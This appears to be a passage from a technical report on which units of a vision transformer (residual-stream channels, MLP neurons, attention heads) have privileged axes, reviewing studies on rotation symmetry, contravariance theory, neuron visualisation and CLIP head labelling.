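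As in the convolutional networks, the Procrustes score was nearly as high as the linear score, so a rotation or reflection aligned two ViTs almost as well as a general linear map. But a random rotation made no statistically detectable difference to the permutation score across all layers. The ViTs had learned similar content, but their channels matched no better than random directions.

We would expect this result from the rotation argument. Kapoor and colleagues offer a different explanation, based partly on the activation function. ReLU outputs are never negative. A rotation matrix that keeps every non-negative vector non-negative must have no negative entries, so it can only reorder the units. ReLU therefore fixes the axes up to their order. ViTs use GELU in their MLPs and often have no nonlinearity in the penultimate layer, which Kapoor and colleagues suggest leaves more freedom to rotate.

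The point about the missing nonlinearity is right, but the difference between ReLU and GELU doesn't explain this experiment's result. GELU also prevents rotation, but only among the MLP's hidden values, so replacing every GELU with ReLU would leave the residual stream as free to rotate as before. For the same reason, the paper's phrase "no privileged axes" applies to the class token's channels and shouldn't be extended to ViTs in general; the experiment also did not compare MLP neurons.

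The study by Kapoor and colleagues also leaves some doubt about the channels. They chose the class token because it collects information from all the patches and avoids the need to pool them. The other common choice is to average over patches, which *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) does to align masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. Patch tokens could behave differently from the class token, although they share the same coordinates. The study also reports 25 training epochs and a batch size of 32 but doesn't name the optimiser. If the ViTs were trained with plain SGD, the most likely source of special channel axes was missing. Repeating the experiment with Adam, on both kinds of token, would settle this with fairly little work.

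### What contravariance theory predicts

Even if nonlinearities make certain axes special, it is not obvious why two networks should have the same ones. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) derive this agreement from the difficulty of the task. The informal idea, which Yamins developed earlier with Cao, is that a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so two networks that solve it are likely to resemble each other.

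Their first theorem concerns two networks, A and B, whose layers compute

$$z_\ell=W_\ell h_{\ell-1}+b_\ell,\qquad h_\ell=\varphi(z_\ell)$$

with $\varphi$ applied to each coordinate separately. The networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns A's vector $z_\ell$ into B's for every input in the task. They are *strongly aligned* if each coordinate of A matches one coordinate of B, up to order and, in the ReLU case, scale. The theorem assumes exact weak alignment at two adjacent layers, $\ell$ and $\ell+1$. It concludes that every axis of A that the task *uses* at layer $\ell$ has its own matching axis in B. With ReLU, the task uses an axis if its inputs fall on both sides of zero and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight.

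The proof for ReLU compares where the two networks' functions have creases. Over the plane $(z_1, z_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ is flat on one side of the line $z_1=0$ and slopes upward on the other, with a crease along the line. Suppose B's coordinates are A's rotated by 45 degrees. The two networks are then weakly aligned before the nonlinearity, but B's creases run along the diagonals of A's coordinates. The next layer only rescales these creased surfaces and adds them up, which can't move a crease to a different line. If both networks use their axes, their next layers therefore can't be linear maps of each other. So the networks can be weakly aligned both before and after the nonlinearity only if their creases, and hence their axes, coincide.

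Task difficulty enters as a count. Let $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of used axes at layer $\ell$ with which any network of the given architecture can get its loss down to $\varepsilon$. If A reaches that loss and has $d_\ell$ units in the layer, then

$$\text{share of A's axes with a match in B}\ \ge\ \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

As a made-up example, if a task required at least 2,400 used axes in a layer of 3,072, at least 78% of the axes would have to match. An easy task that required only 300 would guarantee a match for less than 10% of them, though more could match.

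Yamins and Nayebi also prove that approximate weak alignment gives approximate matches, and that linear agreement at the final layer implies agreement at earlier layers. The assumptions are demanding, though. Nobody knows $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ for ImageNet, since it is a minimum over every network that could solve the task. The guarantee is also weaker when a layer is very wide. The main results cover ReLU and a smooth version of it, softplus, $\log(1+e^t)$, but not GELU. An appendix discusses how the argument applies to other nonlinearities.

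For a ViT, the theory gives reason to expect shared axes in the MLP's hidden layer but not in the residual stream, because the proof depends on a nonlinearity that the residual stream lacks. De Varda and colleagues interpret the theory the same way. Two ViTs whose class tokens match up to a rotation but not channel by channel therefore don't contradict the theory. Attention heads need a separate argument because a head's softmax acts on a whole row of scores together, which doesn't fit the theorem's setup.

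Kapoor and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't test the positive half of the prediction. A direct test would be to run the same matching procedure on the post-GELU activations of the 3,072 MLP neurons in independently trained ViTs and check whether rotation lowers the score. Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor de Varda and colleagues did this.

### A small preference in language models

De Varda and colleagues did find a preference for native axes in the residual stream of language models. They used 12 models from six families, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. They gave each model 627 sentences and averaged each channel's value over the tokens in a sentence. They left out the first token, and sometimes the last, because these often had vectors orders of magnitude longer than the rest, which inflated the results.

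They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a copy of itself trained from a different seed. The average score was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 pairs. As they gradually rotated the axes, the score declined in every pair. The two copies of Pythia-160M had the highest score, 0.30, but it fell about as much under rotation as the scores of the other pairs.

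A correlation of 0.27 is still weak. A channel shares roughly 7% of its variance with its best partner, against about 6% for a random direction. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the highest score on held-out stimuli, and it scored much higher than the native axes in every model. They call the axes "partially canonical", which is fair if "partially" is taken to mean a small part.

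All 12 pairs include Pythia-160M, so they aren't independent, and a peculiarity of that model could affect every one. Two other results make this less worrying. Between two seeds of each of five Pythia sizes, the average gap rose from 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, to 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000. Native channels also tracked linguistic properties better than rotated ones, a comparison that involves no second model. For example, the gap was 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word relates to each of six senses, and 11 of the 12 models showed it.

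De Varda and colleagues suggest that channels may inherit some of this from MLP neurons. A channel that receives most of its input from a few neurons would take on their tuning, and would recur across models if those neurons do. Adam could encourage such concentrated connections because it scales each weight's update separately, including updates to the MLP's output weights. De Varda and colleagues have not tested this explanation, and they stress that a special axis need not be monosemantic.

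None of this is evidence about ViTs, but it affects how much weight to put on the null result for ViT-B/16. A comparison of a few training runs could miss an effect as small as 0.02, so Kapoor and colleagues' finding is stronger evidence against the kind of agreement seen in convolutional networks than against a slight preference like this one.

### Networks that share their first blocks

Channels do correspond between networks that share some of their weights. Brown and colleagues trained a network, copied its first few blocks into a second one, froze them, and trained the remaining blocks from new random weights. With only two frozen blocks, neurons in the later layers matched much better than in separately trained networks. This held for ViTs on ImageNet and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Sharing blocks also made it easier to join the front half of one network to the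 back half of the other without converting between their coordinates.

The rotation argument suggests why. It depends on rotating everything that writes to the stream, but the frozen blocks and patch embedding can't rotate, so the later layers have to read the early content in its existing coordinates. Brown and colleagues similarly proposed that the residual stream might carry the early basis forward. They then made the residual stream of a ResNet-20 fully linear by removing the nonlinearity after each skip connection, and the results hardly changed. A linear stream is therefore not the key factor, but both versions had skip connections, so the test doesn't show how much those contribute.

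Two ViTs fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights start with identical channels, so an analyst can reasonably compare their tuning curves channel by channel, for example by checking whether channel 300 still has the same preferred orientation in both. This comparison would be meaningless for two ViTs trained separately. In that case, the analyst should first find the rotation that best aligns their residual streams, or use a measure that ignores rotation.

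Within a single ViT, a channel's tuning curve correctly describes one direction in the residual stream. To test whether the tuning is specific to channels, one can compute the same curves for randomly rotated axes, which takes almost no extra work. If 40% of the channels are tuned to orientation and so are 40% of random directions, the 40% figure describes the stream as a whole.

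## MLP neurons as units

Unlike a residual-stream channel, an MLP neuron has its own nonlinearity. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a soft threshold, much like the textbook model of a biological neuron. This makes MLP neurons the obvious counterpart to the neurons recorded in brains, but researchers also use the word "neuron" for quantities without these properties.

### What a neuron reads and writes

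An MLP neuron has an input direction $w$, a bias $b$ and an output direction $v$. If $x_i$ is the normalised vector of token $i$, the neuron computes

$$z_i=x_i\cdot w+b,\qquad p_i=\mathrm{GELU}(z_i),\qquad \text{contribution to token } i=p_i\,v$$

The dot product is large when the token's vector points along $w$, so $w$ describes the pattern that the neuron responds to, and the bias sets how strong the match has to be. GELU turns the result into $p_i$, and the neuron adds $p_i$ times $v$ to the token's residual stream. The neuron writes along the same line for every image, and only the amount changes. The MLP's output is the sum of all 3,072 neurons' contributions plus a constant vector.

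Suppose a toy residual stream has two channels and no normalisation, and a neuron has input weights $w=(2,-1)$, bias $b=-1$ and output weights $v=(0.5,1.5)$. For the token (1.2, −0.8), the pre-activation $z$ is 2.4 + 0.8 − 1 = 2.2. GELU turns this into 2.17, and the neuron adds (1.08, 3.25) to the token. For the token (−0.5, 0.5), $z$ is −2.5, GELU gives −0.016, and the neuron adds almost nothing.

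A neuron's output direction $v$ may or may not resemble its input direction $w$. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compares the two directions in the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J, and finds some neurons that erase information from the stream and others that preserve it. A neuron erases what it detects if $v$ points against $w$, because it then subtracts the pattern that activated it. If such a neuron in a ViT had a sharp orientation tuning curve, the curve would describe information that the neuron removes from the stream.

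An analyst can reorder MLP neurons without changing what the network computes, but can't mix them. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), the only other linear change of axes that might pass through GELU is rescaling. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) says that rescaling leaves the computation unchanged if multiplying the activation function's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. ReLU meets this condition, so doubling a neuron's input weights $w$ and bias $b$ while halving its output weights $v$ changes nothing. GELU does not, since GELU(2) is 1.95 but twice GELU(1) is only 1.68. In a ViT with GELU, the height of a neuron's tuning curve is therefore a property of the network, just as its shape is.

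### Three quantities called "neurons"

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) uses separate names for the values at each stage of the MLP. The sizes below are for ViT-B/16.

| Quantity | Name in Odonnat and colleagues | Numbers per token | Does the architecture fix the axes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-activation, $z$ | FC1 | 3,072 | Yes |
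| Activation, $p$ | Act | 3,072 | Yes |
| MLP output | FC2 | 768 | No |

The pre-activation and the activation share the same axes because GELU maps each $z$ to one $p$. The MLP output uses the axes of the residual stream instead, so the rotation argument applies to it. Each of its 768 numbers is a weighted sum over all 3,072 neurons. "Neuron 300" of the MLP output is therefore channel 300 of what the MLP adds to the stream, and it has no special connection with hidden neuron 300.

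*Vision Transformer Visualization* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2022) uses "neuron" in another sense, to mean the value of one channel at one patch. This report calls that a token-by-channel entry.

A neuron's tuning curve can change depending on whether it is plotted from the pre-activation $z$ or the activation $p$. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation depends on the angle $\theta$ of a striped pattern as $z=3\cos 2\theta-1$. It falls from 2 at the preferred angle to −1 at 45 degrees and −4 at 90 degrees, so it reaches the halfway point of its range at 45 degrees. The activation after GELU falls from 1.95 at the preferred angle to −0.16 at 45 degrees, then returns to almost zero at 90 degrees. It drops to half its peak by about 22 degrees, so the neuron looks about twice as sharply tuned after GELU as before it.

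Odonnat and colleagues measured how useful each quantity is for classifying images. They averaged each quantity over the patches and trained a linear classifier on the result, for 15 vision models and 18 datasets. The classifier worked best on the activation in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The normalised input to the MLP came second with 9.3%, and the residual stream after the block was best in only 5.9%.

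Part of this advantage follows from algebra. Averaging over patches commutes with a linear map, so a linear classifier can get no more from the averaged pre-activations than from the averaged MLP input. For the same reason, a linear classifier on the averaged activations can reproduce any linear classifier on the averaged MLP output. GELU is the only step in the MLP that can give the classifier new information.

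The result is good evidence that the hidden layer is worth studying, but weak evidence about single neurons, because a linear classifier combines all 3,072 activations and could in principle do equally well after a rotation of them.

### How far the comparison with a cell goes

Like a nerve cell, an MLP neuron has its own threshold and passes on its own output rather than an arbitrary mixture of its output and its neighbours'.

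GELU's output, unlike a firing rate, can be negative. Its minimum is about −0.17, at an input of about −0.75, and it rises back towards zero for more negative inputs. A stimulus that matches the neuron poorly can therefore produce a slightly lower response than one that matches it even less, as in the 45-degree example above. These dips are small compared with a strong response, but an analyst who takes absolute values, or rescales each curve to its own range, could make a weakly active neuron look tuned.

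A larger difference is that the network applies the same neuron at every token. In V1, a cell that prefers vertical edges in one part of the visual field is a different cell from one that prefers them elsewhere. An MLP neuron with that preference would be more like a sheet of identical cells, one at each patch. It therefore has 197 activations per image, and an analyst has to pool them or pick one. One of the 197 is at the class token, where the neuron might respond to something quite different.

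### Gated MLPs

In some newer ViTs, the hidden value is the product of two projections. The commonest version, SwiGLU, replaces the single input direction with a gate direction $g$ and a second direction $u$:

$$p_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(x_i\cdot g)\,(x_i\cdot u),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

SiLU has a shape similar to GELU's. When the gate projection is strongly negative, SiLU is near zero, so the neuron's value stays near zero whatever the other projection is. When the gate projection is large and positive, the neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of the other projection. For example, a gate projection of 3 and a second projection of −2 give a value of −5.7, far below a GELU neuron's minimum.

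Analysts have to check which kind of MLP a given ViT has, because it can vary even within a model family. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a family of ViTs trained without labels, ranging from 21 million to nearly 7 billion parameters. According to *Track-On2* (2025), the smallest, ViT-S, has standard MLPs, but the slightly larger ViT-S+ has SwiGLU. More models may switch to SwiGLU. *Adapting LLaMA Decoder to Vision Transformer* (2024) reports that using it in ViT-B/16 raised accuracy from 81.3% to 82.0% with a similar amount of compute.

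Both operations in SwiGLU act on one hidden coordinate at a time, so the axes still can't rotate freely. But a neuron's sign is arbitrary, because reversing both $u$ and the output direction $v$ flips the sign of its activations without changing the network's function. A SwiGLU neuron that is "excited" by horizontal stripes would be "suppressed" by them in an equivalent network. The size of the activations is arbitrary too, since doubling $u$ and halving $v$ also leaves the function unchanged. The shape of a SwiGLU neuron's tuning curve is therefore meaningful, but interpreting its sign and height requires the output direction.

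### What neurons in ViTs respond to

In an early and influential study, *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues visualised what individual units respond to. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase one unit's response, summed over all patches. To discourage meaningless patterns, they penalised rough images and randomly shifted and recoloured the picture at each step. They showed each synthetic image next to the real photographs that activated the unit most.

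The visualisation method failed on queries, keys and values, producing high-frequency patterns that looked similar in early and late layers. It produced recognisable images when applied to activations after GELU, and Ghiasi and colleagues went on to visualise 38 vision transformers this way. Neurons in early layers responded to edges and textures, and those in later layers responded to parts of objects and then to whole objects. One neuron in the fifth layer seemed to respond to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it was active on the image patches showing gravel but not on those showing the lizard.

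They attributed the failure to size, because a ViT has to pack a lot of information into 768 query, key or value numbers, whereas the MLP's hidden layer has 3,072. The rotation argument offers another explanation. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves their dot products unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a query's individual coordinates to be meaningful. GELU activations differ from queries in both width and dependence on particular axes, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Running the same visualisation on random directions in the hidden layer would help separate them, because it would keep the width but discard the axes.

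Ghiasi and colleagues also examined CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions by mapping both into a shared space. Some neurons in the ViT that serves as its image network responded to themes rather than objects, including one for music and one for death and morbidity. However, a neuron that looks consistent in the few images that activate it most may also be moderately activated by quite different things.

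Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled units automatically instead of by visual inspection. They studied four ViTs with the dimensions of ViT-B/16: a supervised one, CLIP, DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) and a masked autoencoder. They showed each network 113,305 images and recorded which ones activated each unit most. A separate copy of CLIP then scored how well each of 20,000 common English words fitted those images, and the highest-scoring word became the unit's label.

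Units kept their labels if they scored above their layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 labelled units out of 768 per layer. This number depends on the cutoff, so it doesn't measure the share of interpretable units. The number of different labels is more informative. Early layers had fewer than 100 because many units shared a label ("green" labelled 19 units in the first layer of the supervised ViT), and late layers had about twice as many. The labels moved from colours in the first layer through textures to objects, animals and plants, and ResNet50 showed a similar progression. Fine-tuning the ViTs on birds or blood cells generally reduced the number of different labels.

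Their units, however, were the 768 outputs of each MLP, not its 3,072 hidden neurons. The trend from colours to objects is probably a reliable description of the layers, and it agrees with what Ghiasi and colleagues saw in the hidden neurons. But the MLP outputs lie along residual-stream axes, and the study did not compare them with random directions, so the trend is not evidence that these particular 768 axes have meanings of their own.

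Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, compared individual units in convolutional networks with random mixtures of units, made by rotating the axes. They counted interpretable units with network dissection, which checks whether a unit is active in the same image regions that people have labelled with some concept. Rotation reduced the share of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50, where a ReLU follows each residual block's output. It did not reduce the share in a modified ResNet-50 without that ReLU, or in a ConvNeXt, which also lacks a nonlinearity there. Individual units in those two networks still had labels, but random mixtures had them just as often. MLP outputs in a ViT resemble this case, since no nonlinearity acts on them before the network adds them to the residual stream.

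### What a neuron does to the output

A tuning curve describes what makes a neuron respond but not what the response changes. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured what neurons' responses change in CLIP. They took the activation after GELU as the neuron's value and examined several paths from that value to the image representation that CLIP compares with captions.

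A neuron affects the output directly by adding $p\,v$ to the class token's stream, which a final matrix $P$ projects into the shared space. Summed over each MLP layer, these direct effects are almost the same for every image, so they explain little. The usual alternative is to replace a neuron's activations with their averages and rerun the network. This captures the neuron's effects through every route at once, but many neurons carry the same information and later layers compensate for the change.

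Gandelsman and colleagues instead followed the route from a neuron through later attention heads to the class token. They called this its second-order effect:

$$\phi(I)=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\ p_i(I)\,a_i^{h}(I)\ \big(v\,W^{h}P\big)$$

Here $h$ runs over all heads in later layers, $a_i^h(I)$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$ in image $I$, and $W^h$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to the tokens it attends to. A neuron has an effect only where it is active at a token that a later head attends to. The bracketed term does not depend on the image, so each head's contribution has a fixed direction and a size that varies with the image.

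One way to measure the importance of a layer's neurons is to replace their second-order effects with averages and test how well CLIP still classifies ImageNet. In a 12-layer model, neurons in layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Doing this to layer 9 reduced accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the layer's activations with averages and rerunning the network reduced it only to 52.3%, because later layers compensated for the change.

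Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. For the other images, replacing its effect with the average barely changed accuracy. This is a reason for caution about tuning curves measured with simple test patterns. If stripes never push a late neuron into the range that significantly affects the output, its orientation curve may be reproducible but describe responses that the rest of the network hardly uses.

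A single direction also approximated each neuron's effects without a noticeable loss of accuracy, although in layer 9 it captured only 48.2% of the variance in those effects. Because the direction lies in a space shared with text, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe it as a sum of a few captions or words. One neuron's words included "snowy" and "frost". Another neuron's direction pointed towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its top images contained boats as well as cars. Many neurons were polysemantic in this way.

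They then used the overlaps to make CLIP mistake dogs for deer. They found concepts that shared neurons with the difference between the two classes and had an image generator add those concepts to pictures of dogs. On average, 22.7 of 100 such pictures fooled the classifier, compared with 0.3 when they chose neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, the rate was only 5 to 8 per 100, but still higher than with random neurons. Adding the unrelated concepts in a neuron's description to an image can therefore change what CLIP outputs, so those concepts are not just an artefact of the labelling.

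The analysis leaves out a neuron's effects on later MLPs and on the queries and keys of later heads, which determine where those heads attend. The figure of fewer than 2% of images therefore covers only one kind of influence and doesn't fully measure how often a neuron matters.

### Sparse circuits in language models

Many researchers prefer SAE features, the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder, partly because neurons can be polysemantic. Researchers can compare the two kinds of unit using human ratings, or by counting how many of each it takes to account for a behaviour of the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the second comparison for language models.

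Their main task was subject–verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers like", a model should prefer "does" to "do". Arora and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the highest-scoring units as a circuit, and replaced the others with their average values. A good circuit preserves the preference on its own (faithfulness), and removing it destroys the preference (completeness). A circuit is sparser if it needs fewer units to meet these criteria.

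Earlier comparisons had found that circuits made of neurons had to be far larger than circuits made of SAE features, but those comparisons had treated MLP outputs as the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A small gap to SAE features remained until they also adopted a more accurate way of scoring the units. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits were also far smaller with activations than with outputs.

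Single neurons could have large effects. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", scaling one neuron changed the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 examples.

In the count of 200, Arora and colleagues treated the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so their units are closer to token-by-channel entries, except that they come from the hidden layer. A sparse circuit does not require monosemantic neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to both boats and cars can belong to a small circuit for boats, as long as the circuit needs few other neurons.

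Arora and colleagues suggest that activations do better than outputs because the nonlinearity fixes their axes. This is plausible, and Kearney's thesis is consistent with it. Among the sets of directions he compared in GPT-2, the MLP's hidden neurons represented linguistic concepts best. But width could also explain the advantage, since the hidden layer is wider than the output, as in the visualisation study. Arora and colleagues did not report circuits for randomly rotated activations, which would help separate the two explanations.

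All of this evidence comes from language models, and Llama's MLPs are gated, unlike those of ViT-B/16. For ViTs, the evidence is a reason to include post-GELU activations in any comparison with SAE features, and to be suspicious of a comparison that uses MLP outputs in place of neurons.

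## Attention heads as units

An attention head moves information between tokens, whereas an MLP neuron reads and writes at one token. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads, few enough to examine one at a time. Researchers have found heads that seem to deal with colours, with counting or with the rows of the image. But a head's response to an image isn't a single number, so drawing a tuning curve for it requires first deciding what information to discard.

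### What a head computes

Let $x_i$ be the normalised vector of token $i$. Leaving out biases, a head in ViT-B/16 multiplies $x_i$ by three 768 by 64 matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get the token's query $q_i$, key $k_i$ and value $v_i$. The softmax of the scores $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}$ over $j$ gives the attention weights $a_{ij}$, and the weighted average of the values is $o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$. The head then adds $o_iW_O$ to the residual stream of token $i$, where $W_O$ is the head's 64 by 768 block of the attention layer's output matrix. The queries and keys determine how much token $i$ reads from token $j$, while the values and output matrix determine what the head writes to the residual stream.

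In a toy head with two coordinates instead of 64 and no division by $\sqrt{64}$, the class token attends to only three patches and has the query (1, 1).

| Patch | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.67, 1.39). If $W_O$ copies these two numbers into two channels, the head adds 0.67 to one channel of the class token and 1.39 to the other.

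For one image, each head in ViT-B/16 computes 38,809 attention weights and 197 averaged vectors of 64 numbers. The output matrix expands each vector to 768 numbers, but a head's expanded vectors all lie in the same 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

### The symmetry inside a head

The 64 coordinates of a query might look like natural units, since each has an index and a value for every token. But take any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$, replace $W_Q$ by $W_QM$, and replace $W_K$ by $W_K(M^{-1})^{\top}$. Writing $X$ for the table of all the token vectors, the scores become

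$$(XW_QM)\big(XW_K(M^{-1})^{\top}\big)^{\top}=XW_Q\,MM^{-1}\,W_K^{\top}X^{\top}=(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}$$

so every attention weight stays the same. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that the cancellation also works with biases, provided one transforms them in the same way.

In the toy head, let $M$ add the first coordinate of the query to the second. The query becomes (1, 2), and the keys become (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−2, 1). The scores are still 2, 1 and 0. Patch B's first key coordinate has changed from 0 to −1, with no effect on anything the network does.

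Similarly, for any invertible $N$, replacing $W_V$ by $W_VN$ and $W_O$ by $N^{-1}W_O$ does not change the vector the head writes to the residual stream. The head's computation depends only on the products $W_QW_K^{\top}$ and $W_VW_O$, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats as the canonical description of a head.

This allows more freedom than in the residual stream, because $M$ and $N$ can stretch and skew as well as rotate. A tuning curve for "query coordinate 12" therefore reflects a choice of coordinates.

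The head as a whole is not arbitrary in this way. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier theorem about which weight changes preserve an attention layer's function. In general, the only such changes are reordering the heads and applying an $M$ and an $N$ inside each one, so blending two heads would generally change the layer's function.

The theorem assumes that no two heads have the same product $W_QW_K^{\top}$. Two such heads would have identical attention weights, so only the sum of their value-output products would matter, and one could divide that sum between them in different ways without changing the layer's output. Trained heads are unlikely to match exactly, but the more similar two heads' attention patterns are, the less meaningful it is to attribute a particular function to one rather than the other.

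### Rotary encodings and query-key normalisation

Position embeddings like those of ViT-B/16 don't affect the symmetry, because the network adds them before the first block. Some newer ViTs, including DINOv3, use rotary position encoding instead. It groups the 64 query coordinates into 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the patch's row or column. It rotates the keys the same way, so a score depends on how far apart two patches are. The rotation sits between $M$ and its inverse, so they cancel only if $M$ commutes with the rotation.

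Tran and colleagues prove that, in the one-dimensional version common in language models, the only remaining freedom is to rotate and rescale each pair separately. This leaves 64 free numbers in $M$ instead of 4,096. The pairs themselves are therefore fixed, but the choice of coordinates within each pair is still arbitrary.

Query-key normalisation restricts $M$ in another way. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) adopted it because training diverged in models of around 8 billion parameters, where huge scores made each token attend almost entirely to one other. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, an updated ViT design, also found that it made training more stable. In the form that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) writes out, the layer divides each query and key by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, $\gamma_q$ or $\gamma_k$.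 Apart from the constant $\sqrt{64}$, the score is then

$$\frac{q_i\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_q\odot\gamma_k)\,k_j^{\top}}{\mathrm{rms}(q_i)\,\mathrm{rms}(k_j)}$$

The denominator rules out stretching and skewing, because $M$ must now preserve the relative lengths of all queries. It still allows rotations, reflections and overall rescaling. The gains in the numerator rule out most rotations, which would mix coordinates with different gains. If the products of the gains all differ in size, an analyst can only reorder the coordinates, along with their gains, and flip signs, so the head's query and key coordinates have a privileged basis.

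*Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) describes a ViT whose query-key normalisation has no learned parameters. This alone would leave nearly all rotations available, but the model's rotary encoding removes most of them. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes normalising each head separately from normalising all the heads in a layer together. Some recent language models do the latter, so a longer query in one head shrinks the queries in the others, and the heads' attention patterns are no longer fully independent.

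None of this affects the values. A value coordinate is arbitrary in all of these models, so its tuning curve would be meaningless.

### Reducing a head to one number

An analyst who wants one response per image has several options.

| Response | How to compute it | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention to a location | Take one weight $a_{ij}$, or add up the attention that a token receives | What the head writes |
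| Output along a direction | Multiply $o_iW_O$ by a chosen direction | Output in all other directions, and which tokens it came from |
| Size of the output | Take the length of $o_iW_O$ | The content of the output |
| Effect of removal | Replace the output with its average over many images and measure the change in the network's output | What the head computes, and any part of its job that other heads take over |

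The patch that receives the most attention in an image may not contribute the most to the head's output. In the toy head, patch A receives 67% of the class token's attention and contributes (0.67, 0) to the output. Patch C receives only 9% but contributes more, (0, 0.90), because its value vector is much longer. If the output is measured along the second channel, patch A contributes nothing.

Attention weights also differ from firing rates. A cell's firing rate can drop to zero, but each token's attention weights in a head must add up to 1, even when no token contains relevant information.

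Any number used to score a head should stay the same when the weights change in a way that preserves the head's function. The length of $o_iW_O$ meets this requirement, but the length of $o_i$ doesn't, because it doubles when $W_V$ is doubled and $W_O$ is halved. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scores based on gradients can fail too. Doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves every attention score unchanged, but halves the gradient for the query weights and doubles the one for the key weights. A ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore change even when the heads' functions do not.

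Choosing an output direction is harder in late layers. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, ran 80,000 ImageNet images through several large ViTs and found the direction along which each head's output varied most. In an open version of CLIP, this direction accounted for an average of 50% of a head's output variance in the first layer and 9% in the last. Capturing 99% of the variance took about 33 directions in the first layer and 60 in the last. They found the same general pattern in a supervised ViT and in DINOv2. The output's value along one direction may therefore be a fair summary of an early head, but it misses about nine tenths of the variance for a typical head in CLIP's last layer.

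### Describing CLIP's heads with text

The best-known evidence that heads specialise comes from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, which preceded their work on the second-order effects of neurons. Any sentence defines a direction in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text. A head's direct contribution to the image representation is what it writes at the class token, projected into that space:

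$$c_{\text{head}}=\sum_i a_i\,\big(x_iW_VW_OP\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the attention from the class token to token $i$ and $P$ is CLIP's final projection.

In a 24-layer model that classified ImageNet images with 75.25% accuracy, nearly all the direct effects came from the last four attention layers. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore used their algorithm, TextSpan, to label each of the 64 heads in those layers.

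1. Record the head's contribution for many images.
2. From a pool of 3,498 sentences, pick the one along whose direction the contribution varies most.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences, then repeat.

Some heads received sentences that clearly belonged together. One head's sentences included "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people", and another's described arches, triangles and ovals. Other heads had sentences about colours, textures or places. The pool of sentences may have made these groups seem more coherent than they are, because the researchers had ChatGPT write the sentences and then asked it for more examples of patterns they had found, such as colours.

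The model reached 72.77% accuracy with 60 sentences per head and everything else replaced by averages. This is limited evidence for the labels, because a head of this model can write in only 64 dimensions, so 60 directions cover almost all of its output whatever the sentences mean. Better evidence is that the sentences gave higher accuracy than common words or random directions at every set size tested, starting from 10.

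A test on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds, is more convincing. Models tend to rely on the background and misclassify water birds on land. Gandelsman and colleagues selected the heads with location labels and replaced their direct contributions with averages. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, while removing ten random heads gave at most 57.7% in five trials. Accuracy rose less in two other CLIP models, from 45.6% to 57.5% and from 37.2% to 43.3%, but in both it exceeded the best result from removing random heads. So the location labels identify heads that carry information about the background.

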